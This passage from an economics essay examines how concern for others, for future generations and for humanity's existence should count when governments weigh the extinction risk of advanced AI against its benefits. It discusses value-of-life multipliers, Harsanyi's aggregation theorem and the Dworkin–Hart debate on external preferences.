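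Brady argues for counting the part that favours safety because people would pay for it, which is much the same reason Hanemann gives. Governments also seem to act on this preference. In 2002, less than 10% of US aid to families was in cash, and most of the rest went on things like medical care, food and housing. Governments may have other reasons for this, such as directing aid to people who need it. Brady adds that deaths are irreversible, so it is better to value life too highly than too little. This argument is weaker when applied to AI, because delay can also lead to deaths.

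On the other side, in *The value of a statistical life*, Sunstein (2013) considers regulations whose beneficiaries must pay for their own protection, and argues that making people pay for protection they think is not worth the price hardly helps them. By that standard, the beneficiary's own willingness to pay is what matters, and other people's concern is no reason to charge the beneficiary more.

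The two positions are closer than they seem, because much depends on who pays. Suppose a measure would protect only the sister and cost $120,000. She values it at $100,000, and her relatives would together pay $50,000 for her to have it. If they contribute $30,000 and she pays $90,000, she is $10,000 better off and they are $20,000 better off. The relatives have given her a discount without overriding her preferences. If the government instead charges her the whole $120,000, she loses $20,000 by her own valuation, and her relatives gain reassurance worth $50,000 to them at her expense. The total benefit exceeds the cost by $30,000 in both cases, but Sunstein's objection applies only in the second.

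Mutual paternalism can also benefit everyone. If S is 1 and H is 0, a programme that removes a 1% risk and costs each person $150,000 is worth $200,000 to each of them. Nobody would pay $150,000 for their own safety alone, but each person is also paying for everyone else's safety.

The difficulty is greater when people differ and the government does not compensate those who lose. A man in a poor country might accept a 5% risk from AI because AI would make him much richer. If other people's concern for his survival adds up to as much as his own, and they do not care about his income, his life counts twice and his gains once, so his gains justify a risk of only 2.5%. A government that imposed that limit would protect him by denying him income he would rather have. The people whose concern lowered the limit could compensate him, but they would have no wish to do so for his sake, because they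 do not care how much money he has. Concern only for survival, which counts in full, is therefore also the kind least likely to lead to voluntary compensation.

Giving full weight to concern for other people's survival is hard to defend for an AI slowdown, because most of the cost would be income that people never receive, and those who want more safety could not easily compensate them. It is easier to defend for a safety research programme paid for by the people who most want it.

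Some concern that looks paternalistic may be a disagreement about facts. The woman may want more safety for her sister because she thinks her sister underestimates the danger from AI. If the woman is right, an analyst should value the sister's safety using a better estimate of the risk. Adding the woman's extra concern as well would correct the same mistake twice.

Young children are also a separate case, because they have no income and cannot say how much risk to accept. A survey of adults therefore records no private value for them, but what their parents would pay to protect them can stand in for it. Excluding that amount as double counting would leave the children's lives out of the sum. If the analyst has already assigned each child a VSL, however, adding the parents' amount could count the same life twice.

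### People who can protect themselves

The multiplier is based on the assumption that only the government can change a person's safety, but people also protect themselves. *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life* (Dickie, 2018) shows that how much safety-focused concern should count therefore depends on how easily people can substitute their own precautions for the government's.

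Suppose the danger is an epidemic started with the help of AI, and the sister is about to buy an air filter for her home. The government then introduces a ventilation programme that would protect her equally well and charges her what the filter would have cost, so she cancels the filter. Her risk is the same as it would have been with the filter, so someone who cares only about her survival gains nothing. Dickie finds that when private and public safety are perfect substitutes like this, the sum should exclude what people would pay for others' safety.

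At the other extreme, the public measure works only together with the private one. For example, a system that warns of an outbreak might be useful only to people who have a filter. The sister then has no reason to give up her filter, so the programme makes her safer and the concern should count in full. Most cases lie between the two extremes, and Dickie judges that the evidence on how people protect themselves suggests imperfect substitution.

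An individual could do little to survive an event that killed all of humanity. By this argument, safety-focused concern should count almost fully for extinction risk and less for smaller AI disasters, against which people can take precautions.

Self-protection also gives people who care only about others' survival a reason to care about others' money, because money buys safety. Suppose people spend 10 cents of every extra dollar on their own safety, at a rate of $10 million per death prevented. A tax of $1,000 each then cuts this spending by $100 per person and raises everyone's risk by 1 in 100,000. Someone with an S of 1 minds the increase in everyone else's risk as much as losing $100, so their H is effectively 0.1 rather than 0. The VSL to use falls from $20 million to about $18.2 million, and the risk tolerance in the table rises from 0.5% to 0.55%.

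### When AI also cures disease

The gains from AI considered so far have been extra income. If AI also cures diseases, someone who cares only about other people's survival has a reason to want AI as well as a reason to fear it.

This changes the formula for risk tolerance. Let B be the reduction in each person's risk of dying from disease, and let G be the extinction risk that a selfish person would accept for the extra income alone. Concern for others' safety multiplies the lives saved by 1 + S, and it multiplies the lives at risk by the same amount, so the two cancel:

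risk tolerance = B + G × (1 + H) / (1 + S)

Altruism now affects only the part of the tolerance that comes from income. The woman expects $500,000 from AI and would accept a 5% risk if she were selfish. Suppose she values a 3-percentage-point cut in her own risk of dying from disease at $300,000 of this, and the rest is income. If everyone has the same prospects and her concern for others is only for their survival, her tolerance is 3% + 2%/1.54, or about 4.3%. An analyst who treated the whole $500,000 as income would get only 3.2%, because that calculation includes other people's deaths from AI but leaves out the deaths from disease that AI would prevent.

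The correction could be much larger. In the most cautious version of Jones's model, halving ordinary mortality raises the risk the planner accepts from 1.9% to about 27%. Jones explains that each person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I." and that only the total risk matters. The planner still accepts large risks even if the social discount rate, which reduces the weight of future welfare, falls to zero.

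A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and also discount their own future by 1% a year. The rest of a person's life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of life today. If AI halves the death rate, the rest of their life is worth 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. A person who gained nothing else from AI would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction, because a 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain. Someone who also valued other people's remaining years this way would accept the same risk, however much they cared about those people. So if most of AI's benefit comes from cures, the disagreement over safety-focused concern hardly affects how much risk is acceptable.

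That conclusion depends on what happens if society turns AI down. *The AI Dilemma*, a similarly titled explanation of Jones's paper for non-economists, points out that the planner in this part of the model must deploy AI permanently or never, whereas a real government could also wait. Suppose a ten-year delay would remove the extinction risk, and AI would halve mortality whenever it arrived. By waiting, people would miss out on the lower death rate only for those ten years. On the same assumptions, their remaining lives would be worth about 63.6 years with the delay and 66.7 without it, so they would accept an extinction risk of only about 4.5% to have the cures immediately. The cancellation still holds, but deploying AI now saves far fewer lives when the alternative is a delay than when the alternative is never deploying it.

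People may also care more or less about those AI would cure than about those it would put at risk. Extinction would kill everyone, including children, while most of those saved by cures for cancer and heart disease would be old. Long's general formula allows for this by giving a policy a different multiplier depending on whose safety it affects. If the woman's concern for the people AI would cure has half the weight of her concern for the people it might kill (0.27 instead of 0.54), her tolerance falls from 4.3% to about 3.8%. Tolerance would rise instead if people cared especially about those who were already ill.

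People who care only about each person's survival give the deaths of equally young and equally loved people the same weight, whatever the cause. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of such deaths from cancer must also care about something else, such as whether humanity has a future.

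## Concern for humanity's future and for people not yet born

The woman in the survey example would pay $16,000 for humanity to continue. Adding this amount does not repeat a figure already in the sum, because people not yet born do not answer surveys.

Concern for humanity's future can account for a large part of a person's answer. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a selfish person regards extinction as one more way to die, while someone who cares about descendants has more to lose. Births make up for deaths that come one at a time, but after an extinction nobody is left to have children. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of dying every year, humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, and all years of life are equally good. By the paper's formulas, the selfish person can expect about 91 more years, while a family line of constant size can expect 1,000.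 A further one-off 1% risk of extinction shortens the selfish person's expected future by 0.9 years and the family line's by 10.

The paper's title refers to another result, that removing a one-off extinction risk is worth less to people who believe the world is more dangerous, because they expect a shorter future. If the annual extinction risk were 1% instead of 0.1%, the family line could expect to last only 100 years, and removing the one-off risk would be worth only one year.

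### What living people would pay

In Bergstrom's model, humanity's chance of continuing can be treated as a public good, like clean air, so each person's payment for it belongs in the sum. For 340 million people, payments of $16,000 each come to about $5.4 trillion, which raises the total from $34 trillion to $39.4 trillion. This is correct even if people are pure altruists towards one another, but they should still leave out their pleasure at other living people getting the future those people want. If the woman would give $3 a year to a project for humanity's future and another $2 because the project matters to her sister, only the $3 should count. Her sister's own figure already includes what the project is worth to her sister, who also pays tax for it.

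In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter. They consider a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If these measures cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, the American lives saved would be worth at least $646 billion, on deliberately cautious assumptions.

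Some projects fail such a test because almost all of their benefit goes to people who do not exist yet. The main example is a refuge, a large bunker whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. It would save few of the people now alive but might save humanity's future. To justify paying for refuges, Shulman and Thornley turn to altruistic willingness to pay, meaning what citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. They accept the usual objection to counting this when the benefits go to living people, because concern for what others pay then offsets concern for what others gain. But they see no reason to apply the objection to future generations, who "will not have to pay" for a refuge that people fund today. If 330 million US citizens would give an average of $5 each a year, the annual total would be $1.65 billion, which Shulman and Thornley consider enough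 for extensive refuges.

Shulman and Thornley argue against leaving this to charity because people may be willing to contribute only if enough others do too. One person's $5 does almost nothing for humanity's future, so someone can reasonably refuse a charity that asks for $5 and still vote for a $5 tax.

### Moral commitments and the law

The case for counting such payments draws on the legal scholars Posner and Sunstein (2017). In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, they argue that people lose welfare when events go against their moral beliefs, even if their own health and income stay the same. In their view, an agency that ignores this loss leaves out part of people's welfare, and the best measure of the loss is what people would pay to prevent it. They would therefore include what Americans would pay to protect future generations from climate change.

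They cite several precedents. In 2010 the US Department of Justice issued a rule that required, among other things, wheelchair-accessible toilets. Its analysts calculated that the benefits would cover the costs if the average American valued the improved access at between 2 and 7 cents a year for each requirement. In 2012 the department supported a rule against rape in prisons with a survey in which members of the public valued preventing one rape of an adult at about $310,000. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court struck down a rule on compensation for damage to natural resources. The rule counted the resources' market value and mostly ignored what people would pay simply for them to exist.

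The two Justice Department rules protect living people, who could state their own private values. Adding other people's payments to a wheelchair user's valuation raises the same problem as adding the woman's payment to her sister's. For prison rape, the department used the public's figure without adding one from prisoners. The Ohio case is a better precedent for humanity's future because people not yet born, like a wilderness, cannot state a value.

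Posner and Sunstein infer from that case that an agency acts arbitrarily, and so unlawfully, if it ignores existence value without an adequate explanation, although the court relied partly on the wording of one statute. However, Rowell (2021), in *Ethical Choices Inside Regulatory Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes removing people's concern for others as the traditional approach in US regulation, and criticises it for overlooking, for example, how much people want to avoid passing a deadly infection to their own families.

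Extinction is an awkward case for Posner and Sunstein. They count a payment because the person would otherwise suffer, and they would exclude a payment from someone who wants to protect dolphins but would feel nothing if the dolphins died. Nobody is left to suffer after an extinction, so the woman could suffer only beforehand, from dread, and she might offer $16,000 without feeling much dread. Shulman and Thornley can avoid this difficulty because they also appeal to a theory on which people are worse off whenever something they want fails to happen. Bergstrom's compensation test avoids it too, because it depends only on what people would give up. But an analyst who thinks only feelings matter should count much less than $16,000.

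The $5 for refuges is also open to doubt. Posner and Sunstein imagine a survey in which the average American offers $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic. Surveys might find the same for a thousand other good causes, for a total of $5,000 a year, about twice the median charitable donation they cite, $2,520. If people considered all the causes together, they might offer almost nothing for any one of them. A figure for refuges therefore means little unless respondents have thought about what else they would like to support.

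### When future people bear some of the cost

The claim that future people will not pay is true of a refuge that today's taxpayers fund by consuming less. It may be partly false if the government borrows the money and later taxpayers repay it. It can be badly wrong for AI policy. Jones points out that if AI does not cause a catastrophe, future generations could be much better off, with higher consumption and longer lives. Slowing AI to make it safer would delay those gains, and a pure altruist must count that loss to future people.

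How much these losses matter depends on how far ahead the altruist looks. Suppose the population stays constant and AI steadily improves life over a century, until a year of life is twice as good as it is now. A ten-year delay leaves everyone ten years behind until the improvement is complete. In total, people lose the equivalent of ten years of the full improvement, or five years of life at the final standard. A 1% extinction risk reduces the expected value of the whole future by 1%.

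An altruist who counts only the next 200 years values removing the risk at about 1.75 years of life at the final standard, so the delay costs more than it gains. One who counts the next 10,000 years values removing it at almost 100 years, about twenty times the cost of the delay. Gain and cost are equal at a horizon of 525 years. (For simplicity, these figures include people alive today.)

A permanent ban on advanced AI would deprive every later generation of the improvement, which in this example is half the value of their lives. An altruist with a long horizon would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to nearly 50% rather than a ban. So the same concern for future people can lead someone to strongly favour a short delay but strongly oppose a permanent ban.

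The woman's risk tolerance changes in a similar way. Her selfish limit was 5%, at a cost of $100,000 per percentage point of risk. Adding $16,000 per point for humanity's future lowers it to about 4.3%. But this counts only what future people stand to lose from AI. At $16,000 a point, the whole future is worth $1.6 million to her. If half of that value can never be had without AI, she should add $800,000 to the gains, which raises her tolerance to about 11%.

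A delay would also affect who is born, because it would change when people meet and have children. After a few generations, the population would consist of different individuals. A policy is a potential Pareto improvement only if compensation could leave nobody worse off, and that condition is hard to apply to someone who would exist under only one of the policies. An analyst therefore cannot simply add future people to Bergstrom's compensation test, but can include them through what living people would pay on their behalf or by giving them a weight directly.

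### Counting the future twice

In one variant of the spending model, Jones gives future generations direct weight by adding a term for them to V, the value of a living person's remaining life. The variant assumes the number of future people who count equals the present population. It values each of their lives at twice V, because V is for an average American of about 40 and future people have their whole lives ahead of them. The value at stake is therefore three times V.

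With this change, the best level of spending on AI risk rises from 15.8% of national income to 29.5%. Across the ten million runs, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which it is best to spend nothing falls from 33% to 15%. In the main case, the value at stake triples but spending does not quite double, because each extra dollar removes less risk and the consumption people give up becomes more valuable to them. Jones considers this level of concern for future people a "quite limited degree of altruism", and it is tiny compared with counting the trillions of future people that some writers have in mind.

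For a 1% risk, the extra term is worth $200,000 per living person. If an analyst surveys people about extinction risk and adds this $200,000 to each answer, the woman's $16,000 and the $200,000 may both be for the same future people. The total would then count those people twice, and the duplicated payments would come to $5.4 trillion for the whole country.

The $200,000 causes no double counting in Jones's own calculation, because the VSL used there is based mostly on wages, and a worker who takes a dangerous job isn't putting humanity's survival at risk. Answers to a survey about extinction, however, may already include what people would pay to protect the future. An analyst who wants to combine such a survey with a direct weight on the future must first subtract that amount, which means asking about it separately.

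A total can already include people who have not yet been born. Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion total covers everyone who would be living in the United States in 2035. They estimate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so roughly $129 billion is for people born between 2025 and 2035. If a couple told a survey what they would pay to protect the children they hope to have by 2035, adding that amount could count those children twice. The analyst needs to check whether the total already includes a value for a person, not just whether that person has been born.

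Posner and Sunstein hold that an analysis should count what living people would pay for future generations even if it also counts those generations directly. They discuss an objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined non-swimmers supporting a new swimming pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own, which Dworkin called double counting. Posner and Sunstein reply that the preferences seem to be independent, and that counting American consumers' concern about suffering in Rwanda duplicates nothing. That is true of Rwanda if the analysis covers only Americans, but not if it also includes what the policy is worth to Rwandans. The same duplication occurs when an analysis includes both what a policy is worth to future people and living people's concern for them.

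A better argument for counting concern for others is that an onlooker's distress is a real loss in addition to the victim's. But an onlooker may also be distressed by future people's poverty, so an analyst who counts distress about catastrophe should count distress about poverty too. Nobody would be left to feel distress after an extinction, so in that case the argument justifies adding only the dread that people feel beforehand.

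### Humanity's continuing as a good in itself

Some of the woman's $16,000 may reflect a wish for humanity's languages, music or science to continue for their own sake, rather than concern for future people. This is existence value, meaning what people would pay for something, such as tigers, to exist even though they will never use or see it. Growiec and Prettner observe that extinction would mean the loss of human history and heritage. But they also suggest that the past may be valuable only for the opportunities it gives to people now alive. If so, the woman's payment for her own survival may already include this value.

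Economists have argued about existence value mainly when discussing contingent valuation, a method in which researchers survey people about what they would pay for things without a market price. Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, defends the method, including against the charge that its results conflict with economic theory. Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, takes the opposing side on altruistic values.

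Some of this disagreement disappears when the analyst knows people's motives. Suppose a man would pay to save a forest he will never visit. If he wants to save it for hikers, the hikers have their own private values for it, and Milgrom's objection to counting sympathy applies. *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?* (McConnell, 1997) shows that the right treatment then depends on whether the altruist is paternalistic, as with the sister's safety. But if the man wants the forest to exist for its own sake, his payment doesn't duplicate the hikers' valuations, and the hikers' taxes don't offset it. A wish for humanity to continue for its own sake belongs in the sum for the same reason, even on a strict view of double counting.

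Some economists would exclude existence value for other reasons. Posner and Sunstein cite Donald Rosenthal and Robert Nelson, who considered the concept incoherent and very difficult to measure, and Raymond Kopp, who disagreed. Quiggin (1998), in *Existence Value and the Contingent Valuation Method*, describes an intermediate view, that governments may consider such concerns without interpreting them as existence values. A legislature could, for example, decide that humanity's survival matters and fund refuges without asking an analyst to put a monetary value on survival. But legislatures often leave the details to agencies. As Posner and Sunstein say of regulation in general, statutes seldom specify how strict a rule should be, and an agency with no figure for the benefit has little to guide it.

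Existence value and concern for future people can also lead to different conclusions about slowing AI. Someone who only wants humanity to continue may be satisfied if a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation, and may not mind much if future people are a little poorer. Someone who wants future people to fare well cares how many of them there are and how well they live. Suppose $10,000 of the woman's $16,000 is existence value and $6,000 is pure altruism towards future people, and that a slowdown would remove the 1% extinction risk but make future lives 2% worse. The existence value remains $10,000, but the altruistic part becomes a loss of $6,000, because future people lose twice as much from the slowdown as they gain. She would therefore pay $4,000 for the slowdown's effects on the future, a quarter of the amount she gave in the survey.

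### The number of people who care

If living people's payments represent the future, its weight in the sum grows with the number of living people who care about it. Posner and Sunstein discuss this objection with the example of Sam, who gives $1,000 a year to protect dolphins. If a thousand people feel as he does, the dolphins seem to be worth $1 million, and if all those people disappear, the dolphins seem to be worth nothing. Yet it would still be wrong to kill dolphins needlessly if nobody cared about them. Posner and Sunstein answer that killing dolphins harms both the dolphins and the people who care about them. Willingness to pay measures only the harm to people, which does grow with the number who care.

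This answer works well for funding decisions. If the US population doubled and everyone would still give $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $3.3 billion a year without charging the average person more than the refuges were worth to them. A country of five million people who cared just as much could spend only $25 million, although the same future would be at stake.

In one special case, living people's combined concern gives a future person the weight of one living person. Growiec and Prettner consider a "selfish gene" perspective, in which a parent gives a child about half of their own weight because the child carries half of the parent's genes. Two parents' concern therefore adds up to the weight of one person. The concern of four grandparents, who each give a grandchild a quarter of their own weight, also adds up to one. Concern for strangers can add up to more than one.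 If everyone gives a future stranger a billionth of their own weight, as the woman does with living strangers, the concern of eight billion people gives that stranger the weight of eight.

The total also depends on persuasion. Shulman and Thornley want people who care about the long-term future to persuade other citizens to pay more to protect it. They cite a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Advocates could take this as a sign that many people would support spending on the future once they had thought about it. But the results also make it harder for an analyst to set a price, because the answer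 depends heavily on how the survey presents the question.

Shulman and Thornley defend relying on what citizens would pay because a policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight could demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and no democracy would keep it. They expect their approach to give up little safety, since the cheapest measures bring most of the reduction in risk. That is plausible for refuges, where a few billion dollars might achieve a great deal, but less certain for AI if the most effective measure turns out to be a long and expensive delay.

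## Adding utilities instead of money

Adding up what people would pay for safety from AI gives richer people more influence, because they can offer more dollars even though poorer people may want safety just as much. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) would use these payments only as evidence of how much people value their lives, instead of adding them up.

Many proposals therefore add up utilities, numbers that represent how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI meant to benefit everybody would have to combine all their preferences into one utility function, and that the obvious way is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and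 had thought longer.)

Adding utilities instead of money still double counts concern for others. If the woman's utility depends partly on her sister's survival, and the sister's own utility does too, the sister's life is counted twice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual justification for adding utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, assumes that each person's preferences follow expected-utility theory, meaning that people value a risky prospect by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Society's preferences follow the same theory. Harsanyi also assumes a Pareto condition: if somebody prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then society prefers A. It follows that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

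W = c<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>

where every weight c is positive. A further condition, that society treats different individuals equally, makes all the weights the same.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with the version of the Pareto condition in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, which also covers ties. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society, so social welfare can depend only on individual utilities. Under expected-utility theory, social welfare and each individual utility are also proportional to probability, so a 50% chance of a gain is worth half as much as the gain for certain. The only way to combine individual utilities that preserves this property is to multiply each by a fixed number and add them up.

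The theorem does not restrict what people's preferences can be about. Harsanyi writes that most people's personal preferences "will not be completely selfish" and will favour family and friends over strangers. These preferences define the utilities that the impartial judge adds up, so the sum reflects people's partiality towards family and friends.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* instead states the Pareto condition in terms of what is better *for* each person. The woman might prefer to give up a holiday so that her sister can have an operation, even though this is worse for her. If utilities measure how well her life goes, her concern for her sister counts only as far as it affects her well-being. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the sister's weight in the total may differ.

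### How much each person counts

Let v<sub>i</sub> be person i's private welfare, and let a<sub>ij</sub> be the weight that person i gives to person j's private welfare, relative to their own. Then

U<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>

When an analyst adds up everyone's U, v<sub>j</sub> appears once in j's own utility and again in the utility of each person who cares about j. Its total weight is

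1 + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>

or one plus all the concern that j receives. How much j cares about other people makes no difference to j's own weight.

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, shows how double counting can change a decision. The first of two people is selfish, and the second gives the first person's welfare half the weight of her own. Option x gives them welfare of 2 and 7, and option y gives them 6 and 2. Total welfare is higher under x (9 against 8), but total utility is higher under y (11 against 10) because the first person's welfare is counted 1.5 times. Ng thinks society should clearly choose x. The worse-off person has 2 under either option, and the better-off person has 7 under x and 6 under y, so any rule that treats people interchangeably and favours more welfare must rank x higher.

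If everyone receives the same amount of concern, the extra weight doesn't change how policies rank. In the survey example, each person's welfare gets a weight of 1 from themselves, 0.2 from a sister and 0.34 from strangers. The total for every policy is therefore 1.54 times the sum of private welfare.

This is true only of pure altruism. Concern limited to other people's survival still lowers society's risk tolerance, as it does when the sum is in money.

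The sum gives more weight to people who receive more concern from others. Someone in the survey example who has no sister counts 1.34 times instead of 1.54. The gap between countries can be larger. Suppose the sum also covers a country of five million people who care about their compatriots as much as Americans do, and that nobody in either country cares about foreigners. Leaving sisters aside, an American's welfare counts 1.34 times and a citizen of the smaller country's counts 1.005 times, only because that citizen has fewer compatriots. Hostility reduces a person's weight. If a thousand people each give a man's welfare a weight of minus one thousandth, his welfare drops out of the total, and with any more enemies the sum would count harm to him as a benefit.

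As with sums of money, these differences matter only when a policy helps some people and harms others.

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, reports Eden and Piacquadio's result that, in a large society, any measure of social welfare that rises with each person's full utility depends almost entirely on what people want for others. If each of 340 million people gave every stranger a millionth of the weight they gave themselves, a person's concern for their own welfare would account for only 1/341 of the weight that welfare receives in the sum. Small errors in measuring how much people care about strangers could then matter more than large errors in measuring what people want for themselves.

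### Caring about how others feel overall

So far, the woman has cared about her sister's private welfare. But her sister's overall happiness may depend partly on how the woman is doing. If the woman cares about that overall happiness, her own good fortune also benefits her indirectly, by making her sister happier.

In this case each person's utility depends on other people's utilities: U = v + AU, where U and v are lists of everyone's utility and private welfare and A is the table of weights. Solving for U gives

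U = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup>v

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. For two people who each give the other's utility a weight of one half, U<sub>1</sub> = v<sub>1</sub> + ½U<sub>2</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>2</sub> + ½U<sub>1</sub>. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U<sub>1</sub> = (4/3)v<sub>1</sub> + (2/3)v<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the first person's private welfare rises by 1. The second person's utility rises by ½, which raises the first person's by a further ¼, and so on in ever smaller steps. The first person's utility ends up 4/3 higher and the second person's 2/3 higher, so the original gain of 1 counts as 2 in the total. A gain to the second person is doubled in the same way, so the ranking of policies does not change. Each person still gives the other's private welfare half the weight of their own.

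With more people, someone's utility can depend on the welfare of a person they don't care about directly. Suppose Ann gives Beth's utility a weight of one half, Beth does the same for Cara, and Cara cares only about herself. Ann then gives Cara's private welfare a weight of one quarter, even if the two have never met. In the sum of utilities, Ann's private welfare counts once, Beth's 1.5 times and Cara's 1.75 times.

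The equations do not always have a sensible solution. If two people each gave the other's utility a weight of 1, a gain to one would raise the other's utility by the same amount, which would raise the first person's again, and so on without end. With weights of 2, the equations have a solution, but in it an increase in private welfare makes both people worse off. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) analyses such systems using dominant-diagonal matrices. For these equations, the dominant-diagonal condition is that people's utilities can be measured in units that make each person's total concern for others less than 1. The repeated effects then die away. For two people, the condition holds if the product of their weights is below 1. A mother can therefore give her daughter twice the weight she gives herself, provided that the daughter gives her a weight of less than one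 half.

When a system is well-behaved in this sense, caring about other people's whole utility is equivalent to caring about their private welfare in some pattern. Bergstrom relies on this equivalence in his later work on public projects, so his result that private values are enough also applies to people who care about each other's whole utility.

*Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) uses the same equations but also allows hostile feelings. If two people each give the other's utility a weight of minus one half, each person's private welfare counts for two-thirds in the sum. The ranking does not change because the hostility is mutual. If only one is hostile, that person's welfare counts in full and the other's counts for half.

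### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem alone does not rule out giving extra weight to people whom many others love. His condition of equal treatment requires equal weights on people's utilities, and in Ng's example those equal weights make one person's welfare count 1.5 times.

The theorem does not require the extra weight either. Without the equal-treatment condition, it implies only that the weights are positive. In Ng's example, society could weight the selfish person's utility by one half and the altruist's by one. Each person's private welfare would then count once, and the sum would still satisfy the Pareto condition.

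That solution is not always available. Suppose two relatives each give a woman's welfare 0.6 of the weight they give their own, while she cares only about herself. A change would raise her welfare by 10 and lower each relative's by 5.5. Each relative values her gain at 6, so all three people favour the change. But total private welfare falls by 1, so a society that weighted everyone's private welfare equally would reject it. To get those equal weights by adding utilities, society would have to give each relative's utility a weight of 1 and the woman's a weight of −0.2, and the theorem does not allow negative weights.

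An analyst who excludes concern for others must therefore give up the Pareto condition in some cases, at least as it applies to people's full preferences. Mori does so in favour of individual sovereignty, the principle that if two prospects differ only in what happens to one person, society should follow that person's preference. Requiring a car passenger to wear a seatbelt against the passenger's wishes would violate this principle, even though both the passenger and the government want to avoid an injury. Mori proves that if society respects sovereignty, social welfare is a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, and concern for others can enter the sum only through the weights.

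The sovereignty principle is hard to apply to extinction risk, because extinction never affects only one person. If people could die only in a catastrophe that killed everyone, no two prospects would differ only in one person's chance of survival, so the principle could not be used to determine how to value survival. An analyst also could not tell how much of a person's fear of extinction was fear for themselves. Ordinary risks of death make it possible to separate concern for oneself from concern for others, because people can choose between risks that affect only them, as workers do when they take dangerous jobs.

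Mori also has to assume that people do not care whether they share the same fate as others, but some people do. A mother might want to survive or die with her child rather than have only one of them live. She would then find a shared risk less bad than two separate risks of the same size, and her utility would not divide neatly into a part about herself and a part about others.

#### Weights based on what people think of each other

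Sovereignty leaves society free to choose how much each person's welfare counts. Mori suggests basing this on people's own concern for one another, by taking the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) of the ratios in which they weigh any two people. Suppose the first of three people gives everybody a weight of 1. The second gives himself and the first person a weight of 1 but the third only an eighth, and the third gives himself and the first person a weight of 1 but the second only an eighth. Society then gives the first person a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of one half, which is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 1/8.

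These weights bring back much of the problem. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit people's prejudices, and that someone with many friends or a large family could count for more than someone without them. So leaving concern for others out of individual utilities does not protect the recluse if that concern still determines the weights.

### Which preferences about other people should count

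The philosophical debate about this extra weight owes much to Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are about what people themselves receive, from external preferences, which are about what others receive. He thinks adding up preferences is attractive because it seems to treat people as equals, giving each person the same weight, and he argues that including external preferences undermines this equal treatment. For example, if the total includes racists' wish that a scarce medicine go to white patients, a black patient's chance of treatment depends on what other people think of him.

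Dworkin thought kindness could have the same effect. He later imagined a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the total includes that wish, Sarah receives more than she would if everyone's preferences counted equally, and someone else receives less. He objected for the same reason to counting the non-swimmers who want a pool because they admire athletes.

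H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that this is not double counting. The swimmer and the admirer are two people with one preference each, and the total includes each preference once. Leaving out the admirer's preference would count the admirer for less than one. Hart also doubted that people are treated with contempt whenever they lose because of external preferences, since they may simply be outnumbered.

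Hart is right if the total is a count of preferences, like a vote. But a calculation of acceptable AI risk is usually meant to measure how well people will fare, and in that total the sister's welfare appears twice, once in her own utility and again in the woman's. Hart shows that including the woman's concern is not an arithmetic mistake, but doesn't explain why her sister should get more protection than a recluse.

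#### Grief and concern

Ng accepts part of each side's case by distinguishing feelings from preferences. Ng would count a woman's misery over her sister's death, because the misery is a loss to her. But if she would give something up for her sister without being any happier for it, Ng would leave that concern out, because the sister's welfare is already in the total.

Some economists doubt that the second kind of concern exists, arguing that anyone who chooses to help must be happier for doing so. Ng answers with a thought experiment in which a devil makes someone press one of two buttons within two seconds. The first gives that person the greatest possible happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives the person very slightly less happiness and gives everyone else good lives. Either way, the person will remember nothing, so they can't feel guilt or pride afterwards. Ng thinks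 most people would choose the second button, even though it is slightly worse for them.

Counting grief still gives an advantage to people who are widely loved. In another of Ng's examples, a lottery decides which of two otherwise similar people must die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who love her. Ng expects most people to hope the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. But someone can hope for that and still think both people deserve an equal chance. Broome treats fairness this way, as a separate consideration that can outweigh doing the most good. In his example, a health service could do more good by treating patients who are otherwise healthy, but that would be unfair to the other patients. An analyst could likewise include survivors' grief in the total and still refuse to give isolated people less protection.

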